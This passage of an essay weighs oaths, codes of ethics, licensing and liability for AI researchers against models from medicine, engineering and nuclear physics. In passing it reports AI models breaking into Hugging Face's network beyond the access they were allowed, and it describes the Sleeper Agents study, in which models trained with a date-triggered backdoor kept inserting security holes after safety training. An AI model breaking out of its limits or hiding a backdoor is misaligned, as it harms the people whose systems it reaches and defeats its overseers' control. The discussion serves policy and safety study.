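|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student pledge (1995) | No use of one's education that is intended to harm people or the environment | Consider the ethical implications before acting | None | Work for a better world |
| Etzioni (2018) | Not to "play at God" | Take special care in matters of life and death; respect privacy; consider fairness | Share knowledge with those who follow | Benefit humanity; work with people instead of replacing them |
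| Siafakas (2021) | No lethal weapons, cyberwar, data poisoning or medical malpractice | Weigh the consequences for humankind before acting | Declare conflicts of interest; share knowledge with colleagues | Make AI benefit humanity; understand the universe; improve space travel |
| Gams (2025) | No general ban, but the examples forbid fully autonomous weapons for use on people | Evaluate the effects on society and minimize harm | Publish findings honestly; correct errors | Advance knowledge for human benefit |
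| Suskind (2025) | No tools beyond oversight, control or reversal; no systems designed to deceive | Ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks | Say where training data came from | Improve human life |

The bans are the easiest promises to check, because a colleague could see that someone was building a weapon, whereas it would be hard to show that someone had failed to work for a better world. The oaths differ on weapons, however. Siafakas forbids all work on lethal weapons, whatever the benefits. Gams accepts military research unless the harm clearly outweighs the benefits, so the burden of proof is on the objector and a project with uncertain effects may go ahead.

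Most of the oaths offer little to an employee who discovers that a model is dangerous. Gams comes closest to a duty to warn, with the example of an economist who finds that selling a national bank would not benefit the country and has to promote that finding publicly. Siafakas asks researchers to take all necessary steps against professional misconduct, even at the risk of their lives, but a company can create a serious danger without anyone committing misconduct.

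Duties can also conflict. Siafakas wants researchers to promise to share their knowledge so that AI will be safe. A researcher who finds a safety method that would also make models more capable could break this promise by keeping quiet or endanger people by speaking, and the oath doesn't specify which to choose.

### Two promises in hard cases

Suskind's oath includes the promise "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." Read strictly, this bans only tools that fail on all three counts, but Suskind probably means to ban tools that fail on any one. Every release of a model's weights would then break the oath, because nobody can withdraw a model after its weights are published. That would include the release of the model Hugging Face used to study the attack on its network when commercial services refused to help.

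The word "create" causes a different problem, because an engineer who trains a new model often can't know whether people will be able to control it until they have tested it. OpenAI had limited its models' internet access before the models broke into Hugging Face, and presumably thought it could control them. If the promise covers any tool that might turn out to be uncontrollable, it forbids all frontier training. If it covers only tools the engineer already knows are uncontrollable, it would not have stopped the break-in. A more useful promise would be not to release a system or give it new access until someone independent has tested whether people can stop it.

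Suskind's ban on systems designed to deceive seems easier to keep, but it would forbid some safety research. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. The experiment showed that a developer could train a deceptive model, apply the usual remedies and wrongly believe they had worked. Researchers probably could not have learned this without building a deceptive system.

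An exception for research would allow the experiment, but almost anyone building a dangerous model could claim it. The exception would need conditions that make the promise look more like a laboratory rule than an oath, for example that the model stays isolated, that its makers never release it, and that a reviewer has agreed the question is worth asking.

### The computing profession's rule on harm

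Computer scientists already have a written rule against harm. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. Principle 1.2 of the current code, "Avoid harm", defines harm as negative consequences, especially when they are significant and unjust.

The ACM published three drafts for comment before it settled on the 2018 text. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, compares the versions and objects to a change in the last draft:

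| Version | Unintended harm | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft | Undo or mitigate it | Not mentioned |
| Last draft | Undo or mitigate it; minimize it | Make sure it is ethically justified |
| Final text | Undo or mitigate it; minimize it | Make sure it is ethically justified; minimize it |

In a footnote to the last draft, the ACM explained that it had added the clause on intended harm to make clear that members may work in the defense industry. Becker replied with the example of a team choosing between a bomb that disables electronics and a hydrogen bomb. Both are meant to do harm, and the draft required the team to minimize only unintended harm. Becker criticized the wording publicly in June 2018. The final version fixes this problem by requiring members to minimize all harm, though Becker doesn't know whether the criticism led to the change.

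Becker thinks the final text is still too weak, partly because it never requires the good to be in proportion to the harm. That seems a little unfair, since a harm out of all proportion to its benefit could hardly be "ethically justified". Becker has a stronger objection to the examples of harm, which list "unjustified" injury and "unjustified" damage to property. A developer could therefore argue that a justified injury isn't harm at all. Feinberg's full definition of harm has the same problem, because under it "do no harm" forbids only what was already wrong.

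The most serious objection is that the people who intend the harm also decide whether it is justified. A university researcher who wants to experiment on people has to persuade a review board, and a doctor needs the patient's consent, but the code doesn't require a computing professional to persuade anyone.

The second-to-last draft required members to report signs of risks that might cause "serious personal or social harm", and the last draft made this rule stricter by removing the word "serious". If leaders don't act, members may have to blow the whistle after carefully assessing the risk. The last draft gives an employee at an AI company more practical guidance than most of the proposed oaths do.

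### A "morally binding" accord

President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House on September 29, 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the standards "morally binding", and The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* reports that he also called the document "almost like a constitution".

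The law firm Baker Botts summarizes the accord in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
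3. Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The text has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date.

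The accord is in some ways more demanding than the engineers' oaths. It names the harm that had just occurred, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But it sets no limit on risk and doesn't require a company to stop if an audit goes badly, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its own auditor considered dangerous.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

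Supporters often assume that oaths work. Siafakas believes that someone who takes an oath is "most likely bound by its ethical principles", but offers no evidence for this. Researchers have tested related claims in experiments.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short cases, mostly based on real dilemmas, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

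The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the cases, for students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that lowered a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). Yet 100 of these 105 professionals had said that ethical behavior was definitely or probably important for success in an organization.

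The experiment was too small to rule out a useful reduction in cheating. Given its results, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 percentage points less cheating with the code to 24 points more. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general statement about ethics. Several earlier experiments in business found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and others found no effect.

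McNamara and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a real scandal changes people's decisions, and this result was more promising. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they had recognized any news stories. None of them would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind, but it suggests that teaching engineers about Hugging Face may do more good than teaching them a principle.

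### Honesty oaths

Making a promise is different from being shown a code. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, January 2025) reports the largest experiment on promises, which tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants earned money by doing an online task, then reported their earnings for a 35% tax, with no penalty for lying. One group took no oath.

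Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the tax people paid, by at least 4.5 percentage points. According to Emma Young's *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (2025), the best oath cut the share of tax lost from 21% to 11.6%. It was a plain declaration that the person would report their income from this particular task honestly. Oaths that described a specific consequence of cheating, such as less money for the Red Cross, also worked. Those that did not work included "I am an honest person", "Honesty fosters trust in society", and appeals to guilt and self-image.

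Most clauses in the AI oaths resemble the promises that failed in the experiment. Suskind's text, for example, includes "I will use my skills to improve human life, not diminish it", which commits the speaker to a good character and a social purpose but to no particular act. The experimenters think specific promises work because they make it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves, but a researcher could justify almost any project as improving human life.

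Timing may also matter. The oaths worked slightly better when people took them immediately before reporting their income, whereas an engineer who swears an oath at graduation may not face a serious decision about a dangerous model for ten years. Two of the oaths also worked better when people had to type them out instead of ticking a box.

Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* pools seven studies and reports a small but clear reduction. If 25% of people would cheat without an oath, its estimate implies that about 21% would cheat with one. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested a truth-telling oath in a game where one player could send another a false message. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, although chance could explain that difference. The number of players who were honest throughout more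 than tripled, which is much stronger evidence of an effect. The oath reduced selfish lies far more than lies that benefited both players.

That last result should worry anyone who wants to use an oath to prevent dangerous AI. Most people who cut corners at an AI company probably believe that their product will help people and that everyone gains if it arrives sooner, not that they are enriching themselves at the public's expense.

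### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch government required senior bankers to take an oath from 2013, and extended the requirement to all bank employees in 2015. They swear or affirm, among other things, that they will balance everyone's interests carefully and put the customer's first. A disciplinary body can reprimand employees who break the rules of conduct that accompany the oath, fine them up to €25,000, or ban them from banking for up to three years.

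The oath's effect is difficult to measure. Dutch banks introduced it at about the same time, while supervision was also becoming stricter, so researchers could not tell which change had caused a fall in misconduct. Surveys record only what bankers think of the oath. Researchers can also remind some bankers of the oath before an experiment and compare their choices with those of other bankers, but all of them have already sworn it, so this measures only the effect of the reminder.

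Even good results from the Netherlands would apply only partly to AI. The disciplinary cases there include individual misconduct that employers also want to prevent, such as forging signatures or looking into customers' accounts without a reason. An employee who helps train a dangerous model, by contrast, is working on the employer's own project and breaks no company rule.

### From small lies to rare disasters

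Participants in the tax game knew exactly what they had earned, so it is a fair test of whether a promise can stop people from knowingly lying. Most of an AI researcher's hardest decisions are different because nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be. If executives at OpenAI honestly thought it was safe to hurry the tests before the break-in at Hugging Face, an oath of honesty would not have slowed them down. An employee who refuses to work on a model may also lose a career, while participants gave up only a little money by telling the truth.

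Even an oath that greatly improves individual behavior may do little to prevent a disaster when many people could each cause it alone. Suppose that any one of 20 people could release a dangerous method, and that an oath lowers each person's chance of doing so from 20% to 10%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it falls only from 99% to 88%.

The same arithmetic supports an oath when one honest person can prevent the disaster. If 100 employees know of a serious danger and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If an oath raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of a report rises to 87%. The real figures would differ because colleagues influence one another, but this suggests that an AI oath should concentrate on the duty to report. The proposed oaths barely mention that duty, except for Gams's.

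The experiments' findings apply more naturally to safety reports. An engineer could declare, just before submitting a model's test results, that the report includes every test in which the model escaped its limits. The declaration concerns a specific fact the engineer knows, and it comes when the engineer is tempted to leave something out. The best honesty oath worked under quite similar conditions, although the pressure from an employer would be much greater.

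### Are oaths empty, unenforceable or a pretext?

*Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) collects opinions from people in and around the field. John Nosta, an adviser to Google Health, called an oath for AI more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought simplistic solutions couldn't replace hard work. Siafakas concedes that the Hippocratic oath did not prevent the crimes of Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

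Companies can also use ethical language to look responsible. Google set up an AI ethics board in 2019 and cancelled it less than two weeks later, after employees objected to one of its members. A public oath may do harm if it reassures people who should be asking for inspections.

Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist at Boston University and a visiting researcher at Google, gave D'Agostino the main argument in favor. AI researchers don't need a license and may never meet the people their work affects, so an oath would at least state what the community expects of them. A shared promise could also weaken the replaceability argument by making many people refuse the same work together, an effect the experiments don't measure. But this works only if the oath clearly forbids the project, which a promise to benefit humanity does not.

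Nobody can enforce the oaths currently proposed, but the Dutch example shows that an oath can be enforceable. Siafakas suggests that people who break the AI oath could lose the right to work in the field. No institution has the power to take that right away, and creating one would mean licensing AI researchers. A funder could act sooner by asking grant applicants to sign a statement and withholding money if they break it.

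A company's public promise may also have more legal force than the company expects. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and Baker Botts notes that the commission is already investigating several AI companies. If a company advertised that it followed the White House accord but secretly ignored it, the commission might have a case. However, the case would be about misleading customers, and it might come only after somebody had been hurt.

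An oath with real penalties raises the opposite worry, that people will use it to silence opponents or block research they dislike. Gams's sixth clause commits researchers to expelling oath-breakers from the scientific community and, in the worst cases, removing them from every post they hold. The oath is meant to protect scientists from ideological attacks, but its examples include disputes about how scientists should speak of biological sex and an editor who mocked voters after an American election. A committee with these powers could punish people for their political opinions. In AI, a group that opposed a line of research could declare it harmful to humanity and demand the removal of everyone who worked on it.

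Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. An oath that required expensive audits might have that effect even if the people who wrote it were sincere, because only large laboratories could afford to honor it.

The danger depends on how the clauses are written. A promise not to run hacking tests on an uninspected network is hard to misuse, because a technician can establish whether anyone inspected it. An accuser has much more freedom with a promise never to harm humanity. Gams requires "verified proof" before the scientific community removes someone for fabricating data, and an oath with penalties should require at least as much in every other case. The accused should also be able to appeal to people who have no stake in the research.

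## Whether medicine is the right model for AI research

Most of the proposed oaths for AI researchers borrow from the physician's oath, on the assumption that the two kinds of work are alike in the ways that matter. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors have dangerous skills, and patients usually can't tell whether a doctor is using them well.
2. People accept this power because doctors follow an ethic of restraint, which tells them not to harm their patients.
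3. AI researchers have a similar power over people who can't judge their work.
4. So AI researchers should follow a similar ethic.

The premise about AI researchers is plausible. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic. A review of 62 tools for diagnosing patients or predicting how ill they would become found none fit for clinical use. Hospitals were already using tools of this kind, so even doctors had trouble judging them.

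The premise about doctors is weaker. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the Hippocratic oath was more than two thousand years old, yet American medicine was still in a terrible state. Perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, according to Sharma, and surgeons who dropped instruments kept using them without resterilizing them. Patients sued in unprecedented numbers. Doctors regained the public's trust through longer training, entrance exams and mandatory licenses. The ethic may have helped, but it was plainly not enough, so the history of medicine supports at most an ethic backed by institutions.

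### What AI development lacks

By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many of their lists resembled Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt (2019) warned against celebrating this resemblance, arguing that the principles work in medicine because of four things AI development doesn't have.

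Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests ahead of their own. A developer who builds a system for an insurer has no patient, and the insurer, its customers and the developer's employer may all want different things. According to Mittelstadt, the developer's main duty is to the shareholders. Hospitals also have to watch their budgets, but strict regulation limits how far they can sacrifice patients' interests to save money.

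Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was mostly about professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Later codes gave more weight to patients' own choices, often after scandals exposed what the earlier codes lacked. AI developers come from many fields with different habits, and their professional societies' codes are short and abstract. The break-ins of 2026 could be the kind of failure that leads a field to write more detailed rules, but a professional tradition takes more than one bad year to develop.

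Medicine has well-tested ways of turning principles into practice. A doctor with a hard case can consult an ethics committee, hospital policy and earlier decisions. AI developers have to work out for themselves what "fair" means in a particular product, and two developers who agree that a product should be fair may build quite different systems. There are methods for including values in a design, but researchers have mostly studied them in universities, where developers don't have to weigh ethics against sales targets.

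Finally, doctors are accountable. A negligent doctor can be held liable in court and lose their license to practice. The ACM can expel a member for breaking its code of ethics, but that person can still program for a living. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, that found that merely having a code of ethics has no discernible effect. A code changes behavior only when an organization enforces it and makes it part of the culture.

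Since 2019, large AI developers have written safety policies, and California's SB 53 punishes false statements about them. But these rules mainly bind companies, and an individual researcher still has no professional body to answer to.

### No patient, and no limit to the damage

Two further differences matter more for a do-no-harm rule. First, the doctor's duty not to harm developed for treating patients who can ask questions and refuse treatment, whereas a released model affects millions of people, including many who never use it, and nobody can ask them all for consent. Second, the model's developers may never learn whom it hurt. Mittelstadt notes that people behave less ethically at work when they are far from their potential victims.

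Doctors also tend to make their mistakes separately, and the harm usually stays contained, while every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. Some medical mistakes do spread. A doctor who misses a contagious disease can help start an epidemic, and lobotomy spread through a whole profession.

Suppose 1,000 doctors treat ten patients each, and each doctor has an independent 1% chance of making an error that injures all ten. The expected number of injuries is 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 = 100, and the actual number will almost never exceed 300. Suppose instead that one AI system treats all 10,000 patients and has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that injures everyone. The expected number is still 100, but there is a 1% chance of 10,000 injuries. A rule based only on expected harm treats the two cases alike. The doctors can also learn from the first few errors, whereas the AI system may fail without warning.

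Daniel Roy, the Toronto computer scientist who doubted the value of an oath, told D'Agostino that the analogy between medicine and AI is "too impoverished" to guide research. That seems too harsh, because the analogy explains why expertise creates duties. It is much less helpful for deciding what researchers owe to people who are affected by their work but have no relationship with them like a patient's with a doctor.

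### Building a profession

Supporters of the medical model reply that these differences are reasons to build a profession. American medicine also had few enforceable standards in 1850. Accountants began with informal practices and tightened them after successive financial crises. Mittelstadt partly agrees. He thinks it odd that we license doctors but not the people who build systems to replace doctors' judgment, and he suggests starting with the developers of high-risk systems such as police facial recognition.

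This reply is good on history, methods and accountability, which institutions can supply in time, but poor on aims. A law could require a developer to give some weight to the interests of the insurer's customers, but it couldn't make those interests the same as the insurer's. A license also wouldn't keep a flaw from reaching every copy of a model.

A profession could also make it harder to replace people who refuse to do harmful work. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes developers who discover that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities. If they complain, the company can ignore them and threaten to replace them. The paper proposes a mandatory license for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, with national registers and the loss of the license as a penalty. The company would then struggle to find a replacement,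 since every candidate would have promised to follow the same code. If chemists had a similar system, the laboratory in Williams's example would have had no unscrupulous young chemist to hire when George refused.

The proposal works only if the code clearly forbids the work and the company can't move it abroad. Both conditions are doubtful for the most dangerous systems. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, yet one resigned from Anthropic and the other stayed. A profession this divided is unlikely to forbid training frontier models, though it might well forbid testing them on a network nobody has inspected. Strümke and colleagues admit that professional codes may have less influence than they hope, and that nobody has a good definition of an AI developer.

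### Sharma's license

Professionalization means turning an occupation into a licensed profession with training, binding standards and the power to expel members. Sharma sets out the most detailed plan for professionalizing AI engineering.

Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would need a license to build commercial AI products. To get one, they would study at an accredited university, take required courses in safety and ethics, and demonstrate their competence. Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities, arguing that a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory isn't practicing medicine. Training a model would require a license, but the licensing board would decide whether testing one does too.

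The exemption looks like a mistake after the events of 2026. A license that applied only to commercial products might not have covered the people running the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because one of the models involved was still a research prototype.

Congress would create the board, which would include members of the public as well as engineers. The board and professional associations would write technical and ethical standards far more specific than today's codes. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, testing drafts in clinics and inviting public comment. The care is admirable, but six years is a long time in AI. Experts who began such a manual in 2020 would have started before ChatGPT existed and finished in 2026.

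Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could impose a fine, order more training, or suspend or revoke their license. This could fill a gap in negligence law, which requires an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but can't lose a negligence suit. A tribunal could similarly discipline an engineer whose reckless test hurt nobody.

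If the law treated software developers as professionals, people they harmed could sue them for malpractice. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that courts have consistently refused to treat them this way. According to Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, developers also generally aren't liable for economic losses caused by bad code. Malpractice suits are an exception to the usual limits on recovering such losses, so professional status would let victims claim more.

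Malpractice law would also protect careful engineers, because it uses a standard of customary care. Experts tell the jury what competent members of the profession do, and the jury decides only whether the defendant fell short of that standard. A method that only a minority use is acceptable if responsible experts support it. Sharma wants engineers to record their decisions, as doctors do, so that a victim can find out where the work went wrong. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to push their staff into bad practice.

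### Refusing an order

Sharma's plan would make engineers answerable to people who never hired them. Courts once let only clients sue a professional over a financial loss, but later let some third parties sue too, such as people who had relied on a careless accountant's work. An AI engineer with a similar duty to third parties would have a strong personal reason to refuse a dangerous order, and a rule to cite when refusing.

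A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, if the profession decided that publishing the weights of highly capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not require its engineers to publish them. If a binding standard had required monitoring, the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poorly monitored tests could have said that running the tests would put their licenses at risk.

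This is the most attractive part of the plan because it gives individuals some protection when they object, which none of the oaths do. But it would help only where the profession had already agreed on a standard, and employees most need help when they notice a danger that no rule covers yet.

### Choi's doubts

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, has argued for treating ordinary software developers as professionals. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, is less sure about AI. In Choi's theory, courts should defer to a profession's customs when three conditions hold:

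- Its members have to use a lot of personal judgment, because the science is uncertain.
- Bad outcomes are unavoidable even when they do competent work.
- Society depends on the service in spite of those outcomes.

AI clearly meets the condition about bad outcomes, but Choi thinks it meets the condition about judgment less fully than ordinary software does. Programmers design ordinary software line by line, in many different ways. AI developers mostly reuse the same few methods, adjust some settings and let the data shape the model, and they can measure many of its errors. Experts may therefore come to agree on what counts as careful work. If they do, a jury can apply the ordinary test of reasonable care.

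In 2024, Choi did not think society depended on AI yet. He compared AI with flying in the 1930s, when an influential summary of American law classed aviation as ultrahazardous. Operators of such an activity were strictly liable, meaning they paid for the damage they did, however careful they had been. Choi recommends strict liability for AI for the time being, and a reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell agrees.

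Sharma describes Choi as worried that the field is young and has no agreed standards, and answers that a profession would create them. This doesn't quite answer Choi's argument, because he expects the field to reach more agreement than ordinary software has, and he mainly doubts whether anyone needs the service badly enough to excuse its harms. They also disagree about the law. Sharma says courts will refuse to apply customary care without a licensing system, while Choi says a license is neither necessary nor sufficient.

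The choice of standard affects how careful a company will be. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the expected damage to outsiders from $10 million to $5 million, but nobody in the industry takes it. Under customary care, a company that skips the precaution owes nothing. Under reasonable care, a jury could find the whole industry careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the damage, so taking the precaution lowers its expected cost from $10 million to $7 million, which is $2 million for the precaution plus $5 million for the remaining damage.

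Judging malpractice by customary practice is therefore risky in a field where common practices are bad. If engineers in 2026 customarily ran hacking tests with nobody watching, one who did so might have had a good defense to a malpractice claim.

Strict liability is also limited, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster would cost twenty times what the company is worth, the company bears at most a twentieth of the loss, and if the disaster killed everyone, no one would be alive to bring a claim.

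Choi himself was more open to customary care a few months later. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) says customary care is arguably a better fit while practices are changing so fast. Strict liability encourages precautions only if developers know how to prevent the harm. Otherwise, it just penalizes them for building AI. Choi adds that people who think AI isn't ready for release should still prefer strict liability.

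Many more people depend on AI now than in 2024, so Choi's condition about society's needs is closer to being met. But they depend on models that already exist. A hospital might be in trouble if its diagnostic system disappeared, while nobody yet relies on a frontier model that hasn't been trained. It would make sense to defer to expert custom on running the hospital's system and to apply strict liability to the frontier model.

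### Would the profession protect itself?

Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and the reasons for requiring a license are not always good. On average, states require about ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians. Critics say licensing keeps out competitors and raises prices without improving the service.

Sharma replies that even harsh critics accept licensing where customers can't judge quality, as is the case with AI, and proposes a remedy for each of three ways in which a profession can put its own interests first:

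- **Lowering the standard.** American doctors let state legislatures write medical standards into law, where patients couldn't challenge them even when they were out of date. Sharma wants the federal government to refuse to do this for AI engineers.
- **Failing to enforce it.** State medical boards don't have enough money or staff to police doctors. Sharma wants a well-funded board that works in the open, and suggests letting the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.
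- **Keeping out newcomers.** Sharma would give the board as many non-practicing members as practicing engineers, and would rely on competition law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a state licensing board could face antitrust claims.

Sharma adds that a personal license could help small companies, because an engineer can take it to a start-up. It would help a little, but a start-up that wants to train a frontier model needs enormous computing power more than it needs a credential.

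The remedies are sensible, but most of them rely on an alert and independent federal government. Sharma turned to the profession because government seemed too slow, too poorly informed and too easily influenced by the industry. A government with those faults may not supervise the board well either, and if government is more capable than that, the case for regulating the companies directly is stronger than Sharma allows.

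### When AI writes the code

A license certifies a person's skill, but people no longer do most of the coding at the leading companies. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that figure in a securities filing, along with the fact that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Someone who spends as many hours checking code as before can spend less than a forty-fifth as long on each line.

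*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds wide agreement that accountability is the part of the job that has to stay human. Engineers set the goals, limit what the agents may do, check the results and answer for any risk that remains. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) argues that an accountable engineer has to check the final result and also oversee the assumptions, the decisions along the way and the conditions in which the AI works. The paper calls on Brazil's engineering councils, which regulate the profession, to help write guidelines.

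*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) observes that existing licenses can't express what a credential means when the substance of the work came from an AI system. It suggests that a narrower license could cover one particular way of working with AI, or that a license could make its holder strictly liable for everything they sign, whoever or whatever produced it. Alternatively, an auditor could certify the whole process, including the AI's part in it.

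Auditing the process seems the most promising approach for AI companies. No engineer could pay for the damage a frontier model might do, so making one person strictly liable would mostly create a scapegoat. An auditor could check whether the test network was isolated, who could halt a job and how quickly, and whether anybody read the warnings.

AI labor also makes it less likely that a license would make refusal effective. If a licensed engineer refuses a task, the company can give it to an AI model, which has no license to lose, instead of finding an unlicensed engineer. The law could prevent this by requiring a licensed person's signature before certain steps, such as a dangerous test or a release, so that the company would still need someone willing to sign.

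### Four other models

Other fields have dealt with dangerous expertise without putting a patient at the center. They differ in whom the experts mainly answer to and in who makes them do it:

| Field | To whom the main duty is owed | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient | Licensing boards and courts |
| Civil engineering | Everyone who may use the structure | Licensing boards, building inspectors and courts |
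| Public health | The whole population | Governments |
| Nuclear physics | The state and, through treaties, other states | Governments and international inspectors |
| Biology after the 1975 Asilomar meeting | Laboratory workers and the public | Research funders and local safety committees |

Civil engineering is better than medicine at assigning responsibility in a large team. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The original plan hung both walkways from the same rods, but a change hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. In Sharma's account, the main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The engineer later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers'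 conduct committee disagreed, and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

AI companies could adopt the same rule by naming one person who must approve a release and answer for everything from the training data to the safety tests. An engineer's seal also suits work done by AI, because it shows who takes responsibility for a design, not who drew it. But civil engineers can calculate a load and add a safety margin, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model's behavior. American states also commonly exempt engineers who work on their employer's products from needing a license, and a similar exemption would cover nearly every researcher at an AI company.

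Public health officials make decisions for people who can't each consent. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that it feared would become a pandemic, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis, or about one per 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials had to act for the whole population on uncertain evidence, much as a government would in deciding whether to allow a frontier model. Because doctors were reporting cases, they could correct their mistake, and they stopped the program that December.

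A public register of AI incidents would serve the same purpose. But health officials rarely create the dangers they fight, and they don't sell them. An AI company does both, so it can't claim the trust people might give an official who is weighing other people's risks.

The history of nuclear physics shows how individual restraint can fail when rivals compete over something potentially catastrophic. Early in 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to keep quiet about experiments that might show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. Governments later took control, and the most durable safeguards apply to materials rather than scientists' consciences. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons.

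Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to plutonium, since they are scarce and inspectors could count them. Fithian and Holliday's group bases its "hardwired pause" on this idea. The comparison works less well for a finished model, which, unlike plutonium, a thief can copy. Nuclear secrecy would also be a bad example to follow, because if governments classified all frontier research, outside scientists could no longer check companies' safety claims.

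Biology after Asilomar offers the most useful comparison for dangerous research. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how work on recombinant DNA could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence grew that the risks were lower than many had feared.

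Medicine's maxim offers little guidance for an experiment that has no patient, but the Asilomar approach gives researchers something definite to do while they are still uncertain. The October letter's call for isolation by default follows the same pattern. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so a laboratory that ignored the Asilomar guidelines could lose its funding. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, although many followed them voluntarily. Private companies do most frontier AI research, so enforcing similar rules there would require a law.
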